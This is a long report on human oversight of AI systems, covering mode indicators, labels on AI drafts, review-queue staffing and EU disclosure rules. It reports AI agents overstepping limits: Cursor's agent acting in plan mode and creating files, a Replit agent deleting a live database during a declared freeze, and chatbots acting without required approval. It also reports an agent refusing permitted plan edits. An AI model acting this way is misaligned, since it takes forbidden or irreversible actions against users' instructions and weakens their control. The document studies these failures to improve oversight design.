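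In *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, a staff reply described a known issue and recommended starting a new chat, because the constraint was "more reliable at the start of a new session". This suggests that the constraint was an instruction, which a model can follow less closely as a conversation gets longer, rather than a software lock, which would not weaken. In *Plan mode no longer updates plan files*, a user complained of the opposite error, saying that the agent refused to edit the plan itself, which it was allowed to do, and gave way after two or three rounds of argument.

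Cursor's agent also misread an ambiguous message in March 2026, according to *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing; user meant "update plan" not "execute"*. A user discussing a heading for a plan wrote "let's use it", meaning that the agent should add the heading, but the agent carried out the whole plan. Cursor's staff later said that an update had fixed the problem.

The difference matters most when the forbidden action cannot be undone. Wang and colleagues classified 695 publicly documented incidents involving AI agents and chatbots. In one, from July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database after the founder had declared a freeze on all changes. The freeze was an instruction, and the agent still had the access to delete the data.

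Labels for individual permissions can also overstate how much control users have. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but the chatbot created an email draft without asking. A technical record showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. ChatGPT's chat mode required the user's approval for every action covered by a permission setting, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking. A user who expected both modes to behave the same way would have been wrong. Both products may have changed since.

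For the support team, the retailer could enforce "Drafts only" by giving the system no access to the mail server in that mode. A model that ignored its instructions could still write a bad draft but could not send it. The retailer should test each mode before relying on it by asking a test copy of the system to do what the mode forbids. The Cursor reports are a reason to repeat the test with each model in use, with ambiguous phrasing, and late in a long conversation. A mode is not enforced if the model's refusal is the only thing preventing the forbidden action.

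Some limits, such as "don't promise anything unusual", will remain instructions because no software rule can capture them. The workbench should present these as instructions, not locks. According to Claude Code's documentation, the model that checks actions in auto mode applies a boundary such as "don't push" if the user has stated it in the conversation. But the boundary can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space, so Anthropic tells people who need a firm guarantee to set a rule that blocks the action.

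### Designing the indicator

No controlled study appears to have tested mode indicators in a generative AI product. The closest is *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), in which 66 people solved puzzles with one of two forms of AI assistance or with none. It compared ways of giving help and did not test how to show a mode. The following design rules are therefore based on cockpit research, reasoning about how mode errors occur, and the failures described above.

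The mode should be visible at all times, at the point where people act. The pilots looked at what they needed for flying, so a reviewer will probably look at the draft and the buttons below it. The button label can show the mode. "Save draft" and "Send to customer now" are harder to confuse than a button marked "Done" under a banner that changes. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) recommends displays that are always present for complex and uncertain situations, and ones that appear only under certain conditions for simple situations. It also warns that signals can mask one another. If the workbench already uses yellow for late items, a yellow banner for live data will not stand out.

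A permanent display is poor at showing change, so a mode that changes without the user's action needs a separate notice. The notice should give the old mode, the new mode and the reason, and stay on screen until the user dismisses it. It should also interrupt the next action that the change affects. If the mode changes from "Drafts only" to "Routine replies", the first reviewer to open a draft afterwards should see what will now happen to it.

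People also need time to respond to a mode change. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments with highly automated inland ships in which people could need more than 20 seconds to take control, even in simplified situations. A support team can allow for this by having its software hold all outgoing emails until someone has acknowledged the change.

The system should ask for confirmation before it gains wider permissions, but let anyone narrow them immediately. Switching to "Drafts only" by mistake causes a delay, while switching to "Routine replies" by mistake may let the system send wrong promises to customers. Confirmation prompts should be rare because people can start confirming out of habit, as with other approval prompts. They should also be separate from other decisions, so that a supervisor who approves a batch of 50 replies does not also allow the system to send the next 50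 unread.

Finally, the log should record the mode for every action and who or what last changed it. A Cursor user returned to find that the agent had left plan mode and created almost 50 files, according to *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*. When the user asked the agent to investigate, it produced several theories, including that the user might have pressed a button by accident. Nobody in the discussion could establish what had triggered the switch, which a record of mode changes could have shown.

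The log should store both what the screen showed and what the software allowed, because the two can differ. In another report, *PLAN mode UI button auto-switches to AGENT, chaos ensues*, the indicator apparently switched to agent mode by itself while the system's internal reminders still described plan mode as active. *AC4A* (2026), a research system for controlling what agents can access, logs every permission and its use in every mode, including one that lets the agent grant itself any permission it needs. Logging doesn't prevent anything in that mode, but it lets someone reconstruct what happened.

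These rules get harder to follow as the number of modes grows. The retailer could probably manage with two modes and one fallback. If it wants different rules for refunds, addresses and parcels, it could set them by type of case and show them on the draft, so that staff don't have to remember a combination of settings.

### Testing whether people know the mode

Asking staff whether they understand the modes is a poor test, because people who misunderstand a mode usually don't know that they do. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73% of 115 software practitioners said they fully understood their AI agent's behaviour. Yet almost half of the 18 people interviewed for the same study said they understood it only partly or not at all, and some were unsure how the agent decided when to ask for permission. The two groups may have differed.

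A better method is to pause people during their work, hide the screen and ask what the system may do next. Every question should have an answer that the team can check against the system's settings. At the retailer, a supervisor might ask:

- If you leave this draft alone for 15 minutes, will the customer receive anything?
- Which of these can the system do now without asking: refund €15, change an address, close the ticket?
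- Is this a real customer's order?
- Is the system working with its usual model and records?
- What will happen if you press the main button?

The questions cover all three sources of mode problems that NASA describes. Asking people to name the mode would cover only the first. People should be able to answer "don't know", because otherwise those who guess would get half of the yes-or-no questions right.

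The score should separate two kinds of wrong answer. Someone who thinks the system will ask before acting, when it won't, may skip a check that nobody else makes. Someone who thinks the system will act, when it is waiting for them, causes a delay. A total of 80% correct could hide a serious problem if most of the mistakes are of the first kind.

Pauses are most useful shortly after the mode has changed by itself, which is when the pilots did badly. A team can arrange such changes in a training copy of the workbench. Suppose the supervisor pauses 30 people, once each, a few minutes after a switch from "Drafts only" to "Routine replies", and 9 of them still believe that nothing will go out without them. That is 30%, but with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Even the lower figure would justify redesigning the notice. To choose between two reasonably good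 designs, the retailer would need a larger test, with staff randomly assigned to one or the other.

Repeated testing changes the result, because people who expect questions about the mode start looking at the banner. The answer each person gives at the first pause is therefore the most informative. Mixing in questions about the customer or the order makes it less obvious that the test is about the mode.

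## Labelling outputs as AI drafts, as fallible or as reviewed

A mode indicator describes what the whole system may do, whereas a label describes a single output. The parcel reply on a reviewer's screen might carry the words "AI draft", "May contain errors" and "Reviewed by Marta". "AI draft" gives the text's origin, "May contain errors" concerns its reliability, and "Reviewed by Marta" records what somebody has done to it. Each label is worth the space only if it changes a decision:

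| Label | Decision it should change |
|---|---|
| "AI draft" | How to check: compare the text with the records, because polished wording is no evidence and there is no author to ask |
| "May contain errors", or a doubt about this draft | How long to check, and which claim to check first |
| "Reviewed by Marta" | Which checks the next person can skip |

### Where the text came from

People who review code say they already check AI's work differently. In a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 52.6% said they might rely on the author's reasoning when a person had written complicated code. Only 15.0% would rely on AI-written code because it had passed its tests. The share who would ask for clarification was 70.9% for human-written code and 50.0% for AI-written code. That difference would make sense if the person who prompted the model can't explain what it wrote. These figures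 are self-reported, and the two answers about trust were worded differently.

Labelling text as AI-generated mostly makes the general public believe it less, as *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found in a nationally representative sample of UK adults. The paper also raises the possibility that readers will assume unlabelled text is human-written and trust it more, even when it is false. A retailer that labels only some of its AI drafts could create this problem in its own review queue.

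### General disclaimers

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the familiar warning under a chatbot's answers on 186 medical students. Each student was given three cases, each of which fitted two diagnoses. After the student chose one, the screen showed an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. Students switched 15.9% of the time when they saw a prominent warning and 15.3% when they didn't. Switching was uncommon even without the warning, so the warning had little room to reduce it. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, the trial also can't show whether a warning helps people to reject wrong advice in particular.

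*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Its 400 participants answered two hard logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answers. For some, the advice ended with a fixed reminder to verify it. Among people whose first answer to a logic question differed from the advice, the reminder cut acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 44%. Acceptance of right advice rose from 66% to 71%, a change that could be due to chance. This is the best result for a general disclaimer in any of these experiments, but the reminder did not reliably improve people's use of advice about the jars, and each participant saw it only four times.

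A disclaimer can change what people think of a system without changing what they do with its answers. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A permanent banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less. It did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on anything measured. Because the experiment tested flattery about personal conflicts, it is only indirect evidence about factual errors.

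*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study improved error detection across three kinds of task. For the support team, "Often wrong about orders sent in several parcels" would probably be more useful than "May contain errors", as long as somebody keeps it up to date.

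### Why a permanent banner fades

A banner that appears on every draft can't help a reviewer to find the wrong ones. If 4% of drafts are wrong, the chance that a draft with the banner is wrong is:

(0.04 × 1) ÷ (0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 1) = 4%

Wrong drafts and right drafts both carry the banner with probability 1, so seeing it gives the reviewer no new information about whether a particular draft is right. At most, the banner can make reviewers more careful in general, and that effect is likely to wear off.

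Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements as they saw security warnings over a five-day work week. Attention to the warnings fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, people installing phone apps became less likely to heed warnings about the permissions an app requested. Both declines were smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

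A reviewer who handles 100 drafts a day would see the same banner 2,000 times in a month of 20 working days. Changing the banner's colour every week might keep people noticing it for longer, but they would still not know which draft was wrong. Bo and colleagues expected their reminder to become less effective with long use and thought such messages might suit new or occasional users best.

### Doubt about a particular answer

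A label can be informative if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. The simplest such label is the model's own hedging, such as "I think" or "this may vary", but it is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models, unprompted, hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. At those rates, the support team would get about 58 hedged drafts a day, of which 5 would be wrong. A hedged draft would have an 8.5% chance of being wrong, twice the average, but 15 of the day's 20 wrong drafts would have no hedge.

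How people respond depends on whether doubt is raised about the outputs that are actually wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a puzzle in which a person tells an AI which piece to place but can't see which one it picks. In the study, 210 people viewed recorded exchanges and said whether they would accept each move, with about 42 people seeing each version of the AI's messages. With the original messages, people accepted 79% of right moves and 78% of wrong ones, so they could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding a precise description of the chosen piece reduced acceptance of wrong moves to 57% and left acceptance of right moves unchanged.

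The researchers then added expressions of doubt to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Acceptance of wrong moves fell further, to 36%. But they could do this only because they knew which moves were wrong. In another version, they placed the doubts according to the model's own uncertainty, which for these moves was no better than chance at distinguishing right moves from wrong ones. People then accepted 50% of wrong moves and only 60% of right ones.

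That loss matters because errors in a review queue are rare. Poelitz and colleagues added the model's own doubts to a precise description. If the support team did the same and saw the same changes, reviewers would stop one or two more wrong drafts a day and hold up about 89 more correct ones.

More detailed displays of uncertainty are not necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw either no display of uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word. None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate. Shading each word raised overall agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step reduced how often people clicked on source links, from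 56% of cases without any display to 32%. Some people seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

The experiments define acceptance differently, so in this table only the change within each row is meaningful:

| Label added | Accepted wrong answers | Accepted right answers |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder, logic questions (Bo) | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted, logic questions (Bo) | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% |
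| One score for the answer (Villavicencio) | 52% → 55% | 83% → 77% |
| Shading on each word (Villavicencio) | 52% → 57% | 83% → 89% |
| Doubts on wrong moves only (Poelitz) | 57% → 36% | 79% → 74% |
| Doubts from the model's own uncertainty (Poelitz) | 57% → 50% | 79% → 60% |

Several of these changes could be due to chance, including both changes for the single score. Still, only marking doubt on real errors sharply reduced acceptance of wrong answers without much reducing acceptance of right ones. A designer should therefore look for signals from outside the model. The traffic-light ratings that accompanied better diagnoses in the trial of 72 physicians came from three other models. The retailer has an even simpler signal, because software can check whether a delivery date in a draft matches the order record.

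Labels that express high confidence carry a different risk, that people will misread them or take them as a reason not to check. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "high confidence" and "85%". Some read the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One assumed that a very confident system had already double-checked its answer, so there was no need to check again. In a follow-up experiment, 5,151 people rated a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, and the type of label made only small differences to how accurate or trustworthy they found it. The experiment did not measure whether they would have acted on the answer. A workbench could flag specific doubts and leave out "high confidence" labels, but reviewers would still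 need to know that most errors may not be flagged.

### What "reviewed" leads people to assume

A "reviewed" label is meant to save work. If a reviewer has compared the delivery date with the order record, the approver does not need to do so again. But the approver may also skip things the reviewer did not check.

No experiment appears to have tested whether a "reviewed" label makes the next reader check less. The closest evidence comes from the simulated chemical plant experiment, where people checked less if they believed a partner was making the same checks. That partner was working at the same time. A "reviewed" label might reduce checking more, because it makes the work look complete.

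Trust ratings are weaker evidence because they don't show how carefully people read. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated their trust in a commenter at 3.69 on average when the label was "Human", 3.06 for "AI+Human" and 2.93 for "AI". Adding a person to the AI label made little difference, and possibly none, but the "AI+Human" label did not mean that anyone had checked the comment.

*Verified, not generated* (2026) suggests that such labels could also encourage checking. It describes university study materials that a model produced from the course's own documents and a named expert checked before release, with a label disclosing both facts. It cites earlier research in which credibility indicators on health websites prompted people to reconsider their first judgements. A verification label may have that effect on a student with time to think, but an approver with 200 letters to release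 has a strong reason to treat it as permission to release them without checking.

A "reviewed" label is misleading if the reviewer only clicked a button, which can happen on platforms that count sending an unchanged draft as approval. An "edited by" label is not much safer, because some physicians who edited incorrect drafts left the errors in.

### Wording that states what was checked

A label on reviewed work should name the claim, the evidence and the person, and then state what nobody has checked:

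| Instead of | The workbench could show |
|---|---|
| "Reviewed" | "Delivery date checked against order record, Marta, 14:20. Returns advice not checked." |
| "Approved" | "Released by Marta. No records opened." |
| "AI-checked" | "Software matched refund amount to order. Nothing else checked." |
| "May contain errors" | "No record found for this delivery date." |

Software should fill in as much of the label as it can from its own logs instead of relying on tick-boxes. Logs can show that a reviewer opened the order record, but not that they read it, so the words "checked against" should appear only when the reviewer has confirmed that particular claim. If someone later changes a confirmed delivery date, the label should disappear until somebody checks the new date.

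This wording is untested, and people may stop noticing it too, although it at least varies from draft to draft. If space is short, the unchecked part should stay, because that is what the next reader still has to check.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act is mainly about origin. The Digital Omnibus postponed the oversight duties for high-risk systems, but Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that it covers systems whether or not they are high-risk. It contains four main duties, each with exceptions:

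- Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data must inform the people exposed to them.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

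Human review or editorial control removes the duty to disclose that published text is AI-generated, but only if a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A publisher that accepts responsibility for text nobody has reviewed does not qualify for this exception. The article does not specify how thorough the review must be, so a publisher relying on the exception would be wise to keep a record of what its editor checked. Readers may see no AI label on text that still contains errors the reviewer missed.

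The Digital Omnibus gave generative systems on the market before 2 August extra time to add the machine-readable marking, according to Ropes & Gray. That extension ended on 2 December 2026, so all four duties now apply. On 20 July the European Commission published guidelines, which CMS describes as non-binding. Companies can also use a code of practice to help show that they comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

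The retailer's emails about parcels are private messages, so the duty to disclose that published text is AI-generated does not cover them. In "Routine replies", the system answers customers itself, so the retailer probably has to tell them that they are dealing with AI. In "Drafts only", a member of staff sends each message, so the retailer probably does not have to tell them. If a model wrote a public web page about a dangerous product, the retailer would probably have to disclose that, unless someone had reviewed the text and the retailer took editorial responsibility for it.

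## Sizing the review queue and setting its deadlines

A reviewer can confirm a delivery date only if the queue leaves time to open the order record. Arrival rate is the number of items that enter the queue per hour. Attention per item is the reviewer time each item takes, including any later repair. Multiplying the two gives the work that arrives each hour, and utilisation is that work as a share of the time reviewers have. Waiting time is how long an item sits in the queue before anyone starts on it.

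If utilisation stays above 100%, either the backlog grows or reviewers read less. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which covers AI output in high-stakes fields, argues that human oversight then exists only in name. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) also compares workload with capacity, for scientific papers, and assumes that checking becomes selective once claims arrive faster than reviewers can verify them. A short queue therefore doesn't prove that a team has enough staff.

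### The waiting-time formula

Queues form well below 100% utilisation because work arrives unevenly. The reviewer can't save idle minutes for later, so when five customers write at once, four have to wait.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model AI-assisted work with the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a result from the 1930s for a single queue with random arrivals:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S

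Here ρ is utilisation, S is the average attention per item, and c is the standard deviation of that attention divided by S. The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is 4 at 80% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, so a small increase in work can greatly lengthen the wait in a busy queue.

The factor (1 + c²)/2 measures how variation in review time affects the wait. It is 0.5 if every item takes the same time and 1 if the standard deviation equals the average, so the wait is twice as long in the second case. While a reviewer spends half an hour on one difficult repair, everything that arrives waits behind it. Quick items don't fully make up for this, because some of the time they save comes when the queue is empty.

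### One reviewer, with and without AI drafts

Suppose one member of the support team answers 8 messages an hour by hand. Each takes 6 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. That is 48 minutes of work an hour, or 80% utilisation, and c² is 0.25:

4 × 0.625 × 6 = 15 minutes

Now an AI system drafts the replies. The reviewer spends 2 minutes on each draft, but 10% contain an error that gets past review and comes back for 30 minutes of repair. Average attention falls to 5 minutes (2 + 0.10 × 30) and utilisation to 67%. But most items now take 2 minutes and a few take 32, so the standard deviation rises to 9 minutes and c² to 3.24:

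2 × 2.12 × 5 = 21.2 minutes

The reviewer does less work and customers wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo call this gap between average task time and waiting time the "variance wedge". AI drafts are still valuable when the team is busy:

| Items an hour | Average wait by hand | AI drafts, 2 minutes of review | AI drafts, 1 minute of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 minutes | 21 minutes | 36 minutes |
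| 9 | 34 minutes | 32 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 10 | Grows without limit | 53 minutes | 145 minutes |
| 11 | Grows without limit | 117 minutes | Grows without limit |

If reviewing each AI draft takes 2 minutes, using drafts shortens the wait once more than about 8.9 messages arrive each hour. At 11 an hour, a reviewer writing every reply by hand would face 66 minutes of work every hour, and the queue would grow without limit. To keep the queue stable at that rate, at least 55% of messages must get AI drafts.

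With an average wait of 117 minutes, the retailer would still miss its service target of deciding 95% of drafts within four hours. In a very busy queue, roughly one item in 20 waits at least three times the average, or nearly six hours here. These are long-run figures, so a queue that starts each morning empty may not reach them by evening.

The last column shows what happens if the reviewer tries to catch up by halving the review time, assuming that repairs then rise from 10% to 15% of drafts. Average attention per draft rises to 5.5 minutes (1 + 0.15 × 30). At 11 items an hour, utilisation reaches 100.8% and the queue grows without limit. The excess is only half a minute of work an hour, so the team could take weeks to distinguish it from normal variation.

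Reading each draft for longer can shorten the queue. If a third minute of review reduced repairs by one third, as the second minute did, 6.7% of drafts would come back for repair. Reviewers would still spend an average of 5 minutes on each draft, but with fewer long repairs, the wait at 11 drafts an hour would fall from 117 to 89 minutes.

These figures depend on counting repairs as part of the reviewer's workload. If the retailer sends repairs to a separate complaints team, the reviewer's utilisation at 8 items an hour appears to be 27% and the average wait is about 22 seconds. A manager who saw only those figures might conclude that the reviewer could handle three times as many drafts. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI looks artificially cheap when escaped errors become work for customers, auditors or other departments.

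### Why a busy queue makes it rational to check less

So far the review time has been fixed. Bartolucci and Vivo also ask how long a reviewer should spend on a draft after a quick look has given some idea of its risk. They assume that each further minute finds a constant share of the remaining errors, as Lijo does. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above this threshold:

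(cost of a minute of review × average minutes to find an error) ÷ cost of an escaped error

A minute spent on one draft also delays every item behind it, so the total time lost grows as the queue fills. In Lijo's example, the threshold for reading a draft was an error rate of 0.85%. If congestion raised the total time lost to five minutes for each minute of reading, the threshold would rise above 4%. For a support team whose drafts are wrong 4% of the time and all look equally risky, sending every draft unread would then be the better choice by this calculation.

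Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which risky drafts become more common while the arrival rate stays the same. The riskier drafts need more review and repair, which raises utilisation from 50% to 62%. The threshold for checking a draft rises from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9%. Reviewers following the rule would therefore stop checking drafts with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, even though more such drafts were arriving.

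This is "rational" only in that it makes the best use of too little time. The model treats the number of reviewers as fixed, but an organisation can hire more. It also assumes that reviewers give full weight to the harm an error causes. Most of that harm falls on other people, so real reviewers could check even less than the model's optimum.

The result is mathematical and uses no data from real reviewers. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the error curve for convenience and assumed that the average repair time doesn't depend on how carefully someone reviewed the draft. They say a heavier load plausibly, but not automatically, always raises the threshold. The model also treats the whole team as one very fast worker. In a real team of five, one person's half-hour repair leaves the other four free to continue, so the formula probably overstates the wait. It may be more accurate where everything depends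 on one senior specialist.

The model assumes that arrivals are random but not clustered, while real customers often write in bursts, such as after a delivery van breaks down. A related approximation accounts for this by replacing the 1 in (1 + c²) with a measure of how bursty arrivals are. Bartolucci and Vivo expect bursts to make the variance wedge worse, but the approximation gives the opposite result in the support example. If the measure is 3, the average wait at 8 items an hour is 39 minutes by hand and 31 minutes with AI drafts, because bursts lengthen waits more when utilisation is already high. A team should therefore apply the formula to its own arrival records before deciding that AI drafts will slow it down.

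### What time pressure does to reviewers

Experiments show that people in a hurry often accept more wrong advice, although the effect depends on the task. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 people solved logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to imaginary aliens. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, and otherwise a second-best or wrong one. Some participants saw a timer with a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle.

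When the recommendation appeared with the puzzle, people without a timer followed 41% of the wrong or second-best recommendations, and people with a timer followed 59%. When people had to answer before seeing the recommendation, those without a timer followed 36% and those with a timer followed 44%, a smaller rise that could be due to chance. These results favour asking reviewers for their own answer first when a mistake would be serious, though under time pressure, answering first took people 55 seconds per puzzle instead of 41.

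When people saw the AI's recommendation from the start, the timer made them work almost twice as fast and lowered their average score only from 77% to 74%, because the AI was usually right. Without AI, the average score fell from 66% to 51%. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss that people were accepting more wrong recommendations.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no significant rise. Each person alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and those who had worked under a time limit kept up their faster pace after it was removed. If support staff behave the same way, a team that skims drafts to clear a backlog may keep skimming after the backlog is gone.

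In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, wrong AI estimates overturned correct judgements no more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger. In these cases, the final figure was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with a 10-second countdown and 19.4 without one. Each average comes from only 19 cases.

Tangermann's *Just Giving Up* describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania on people's willingness to accept a chatbot's answers. In one experiment, half of the 485 participants had a 30-second limit per puzzle, according to PsyPost. Digital Today reports that the limit reduced the share of people who overturned wrong answers by 12 percentage points.

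Evidence from real workplaces is less exact. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* cites a study of judges who were supposed to read each case file and then compare their conclusion with an AI system's. Under heavy time pressure, they often followed the recommendation without reading the file separately.

Time pressure can also make AI more useful. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read conflicting documents and write a reasoned decision. People who had a language model from the start wrote better essays than those who began without one when they had 10 minutes, but worse essays when they had 30. Writing an essay is different from checking a draft, but the result suggests that removing the AI is a poor way to make up for too little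 time.

### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, spent almost no time reviewing claims that an algorithm had flagged. The algorithm, which was much older than generative AI, flagged claims in which the test or procedure did not match a list of accepted diagnoses. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient files. One former employee said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

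Internal documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in that time. Reviewing them for even one minute each would have taken about 2,000 hours, roughly six times what a full-time employee works in two months. Multiplying the number of claims by a realistic reading time would have shown that individual review was impossible.

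Each month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard of how many of these cases they had cleared. The company expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so most wrong denials would never have added to its workload. One patient did appeal the denial of a $350 blood test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor found that it had been necessary.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and that reviews took place after patients had received care. The documents show that a qualified doctor's signature can be very weak evidence of review, though they do not show how many of the denials were wrong.

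### Staffing and limits on incoming work

Staffing should start from the time that a proper check takes. Under the assumptions used earlier for the support queue, catching 60% of errors takes 55 seconds per draft, or 7.6 hours a day for 500 drafts. If the 8 errors that escape each come back for 30 minutes of repair, the total is 11.6 hours, before any time for correcting the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose each reviewer can spend six hours a day on the queue:

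| Desired catch rate | Work per day | Reviewers | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11.6 hours | 2 | 97% |
| 60% | 11.6 hours | 3 | 65% |
| 90% | 20.2 hours | 4 | 84% |

Two reviewers appear to be enough, but they leave almost no slack for a busy morning or a sick colleague. The calculation also needs repeating for the busiest hours. If half of the day's work arrived in the first two hours, even three reviewers would be busy 97% of the time during those hours.

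Managers may treat the time AI saves as spare capacity and assign more work. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* found clinicians on online forums predicting this, including one who expected administrators to fill any time saved with more cases. These were predictions and complaints, so they don't show how often it happens. An organisation can guard against it by setting a minimum review time per item before it sets the number of items.

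The practitioner blog post *Your Review Queue Is Where the Autonomy Promise Goes to Die* (tianpan.co) recommends tracking the ratio of arriving items to completed ones. If the ratio stays above 1 for several days, the team should automatically add reviewers or reduce what the AI system may do. This is sensible, but reviewers can keep the ratio at 1 by reading less. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that code reviews of AI agents' work took longer to complete while reviewers left fewer comments, a pattern consistent with growing workload. A team should therefore track reading time as well as the backlog.

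In the system the blog post describes, items below the confidence threshold go to a person, so raising the threshold would lengthen the queue, not shorten it as the post suggests. Lowering it would shorten the queue, but only by releasing more output unread. A safer way to reduce the load is to stop using AI for the kinds of cases that need the most review and repair.

A limit on incoming work is most effective when the AI output is optional. A marketing team can stop generating product descriptions when 50 are waiting. If the retailer stops drafting replies with AI, customers will keep writing and staff will have to answer by hand. With one reviewer, as in the example, answering by hand would make things worse once more than about 9 messages an hour were arriving, so the support team would need people from elsewhere.

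### Order of service and deadlines by risk

If reviewers answer messages in the order they arrive, an urgent question about an allergy could wait behind 40 questions about parcels. A priority lane fixes this and adds little to everyone else's wait if few items qualify. For the reviewer with AI drafts and 11 items an hour, the average wait is 117 minutes. If one item in ten goes to the front and these items take as long to review as the others, the standard formula for priority queues gives the urgent items an average wait of 11 minutes and the rest 128. If half of all items counted as urgent, they would wait about 18 minutes and the rest 215.

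Marking an item urgent shortens its wait but does not give the reviewer more time to read it. The item may even get less attention because everyone knows it is urgent. The retailer could put one person at a time in charge of the urgent lane, with no target for the number of items handled.

Deadlines should depend on how much harm a delay would cause. The blog post's examples range from seconds for a customer watching a refund screen to hours for a post awaiting publication. A risky item doesn't always need a short deadline. A large refund can usually wait until the next day, and a short deadline would only encourage the approver to rush it.

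### When a deadline lapses

The organisation also has to decide what the software does with an item that nobody has reviewed in time. It can hold the item, escalate it to someone else or release it unread. For the retailer, the rules might be:

| Item | Deadline | If nobody has decided by then |
|---|---|---|
| Reply that gives a delivery date | 4 hours | Hold it, and tell the customer that the answer will be late |
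| Large refund | 1 working day | Escalate to a second approver |
| Address change on an order | 1 hour before dispatch | Hold the parcel |
| Question about an allergy | 30 minutes | Escalate to another specialist, and tell the customer not to use the product yet |
| Doubtful heading on a support ticket | 1 day | Release it, and record that nobody reviewed it |

Holding an item is the safest choice when delay does little harm, but it lets the backlog grow, and customers notice the delay. Escalation works only if the person who receives the item has time set aside for it. If the second approver is already at 95% utilisation, escalation just moves the item from one queue to another.

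Automatic release at the deadline should be limited to output that the organisation would accept unread, because it removes review when reviewers are busiest. It also makes a speed target almost impossible to miss. If drafts go out automatically after four hours, every draft leaves the queue within four hours, including those nobody opened. The log should therefore count automatically released drafts separately, and the workbench should never label them "reviewed". A "Routine replies" mode that sends each draft after ten minutes is also automatic release, so it should cover only replies that the organisation would accept unread.

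### Why a speed target needs a quality measure

A target for speed alone rewards whichever decision takes the least time, which is often agreeing with the system. On most workbenches, approving a draft is quicker than rejecting or correcting it. For Cigna's doctors, the quickest decision was to deny the claim, because the algorithm had already proposed the denial.

Patent examination provides evidence of how time limits affect real review work. A US examiner has to grant a patent unless they can find and explain a reason to reject it, so running out of time favours approval. Examiners get less time per application with each promotion. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and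 that the additional patents were of below-average quality.

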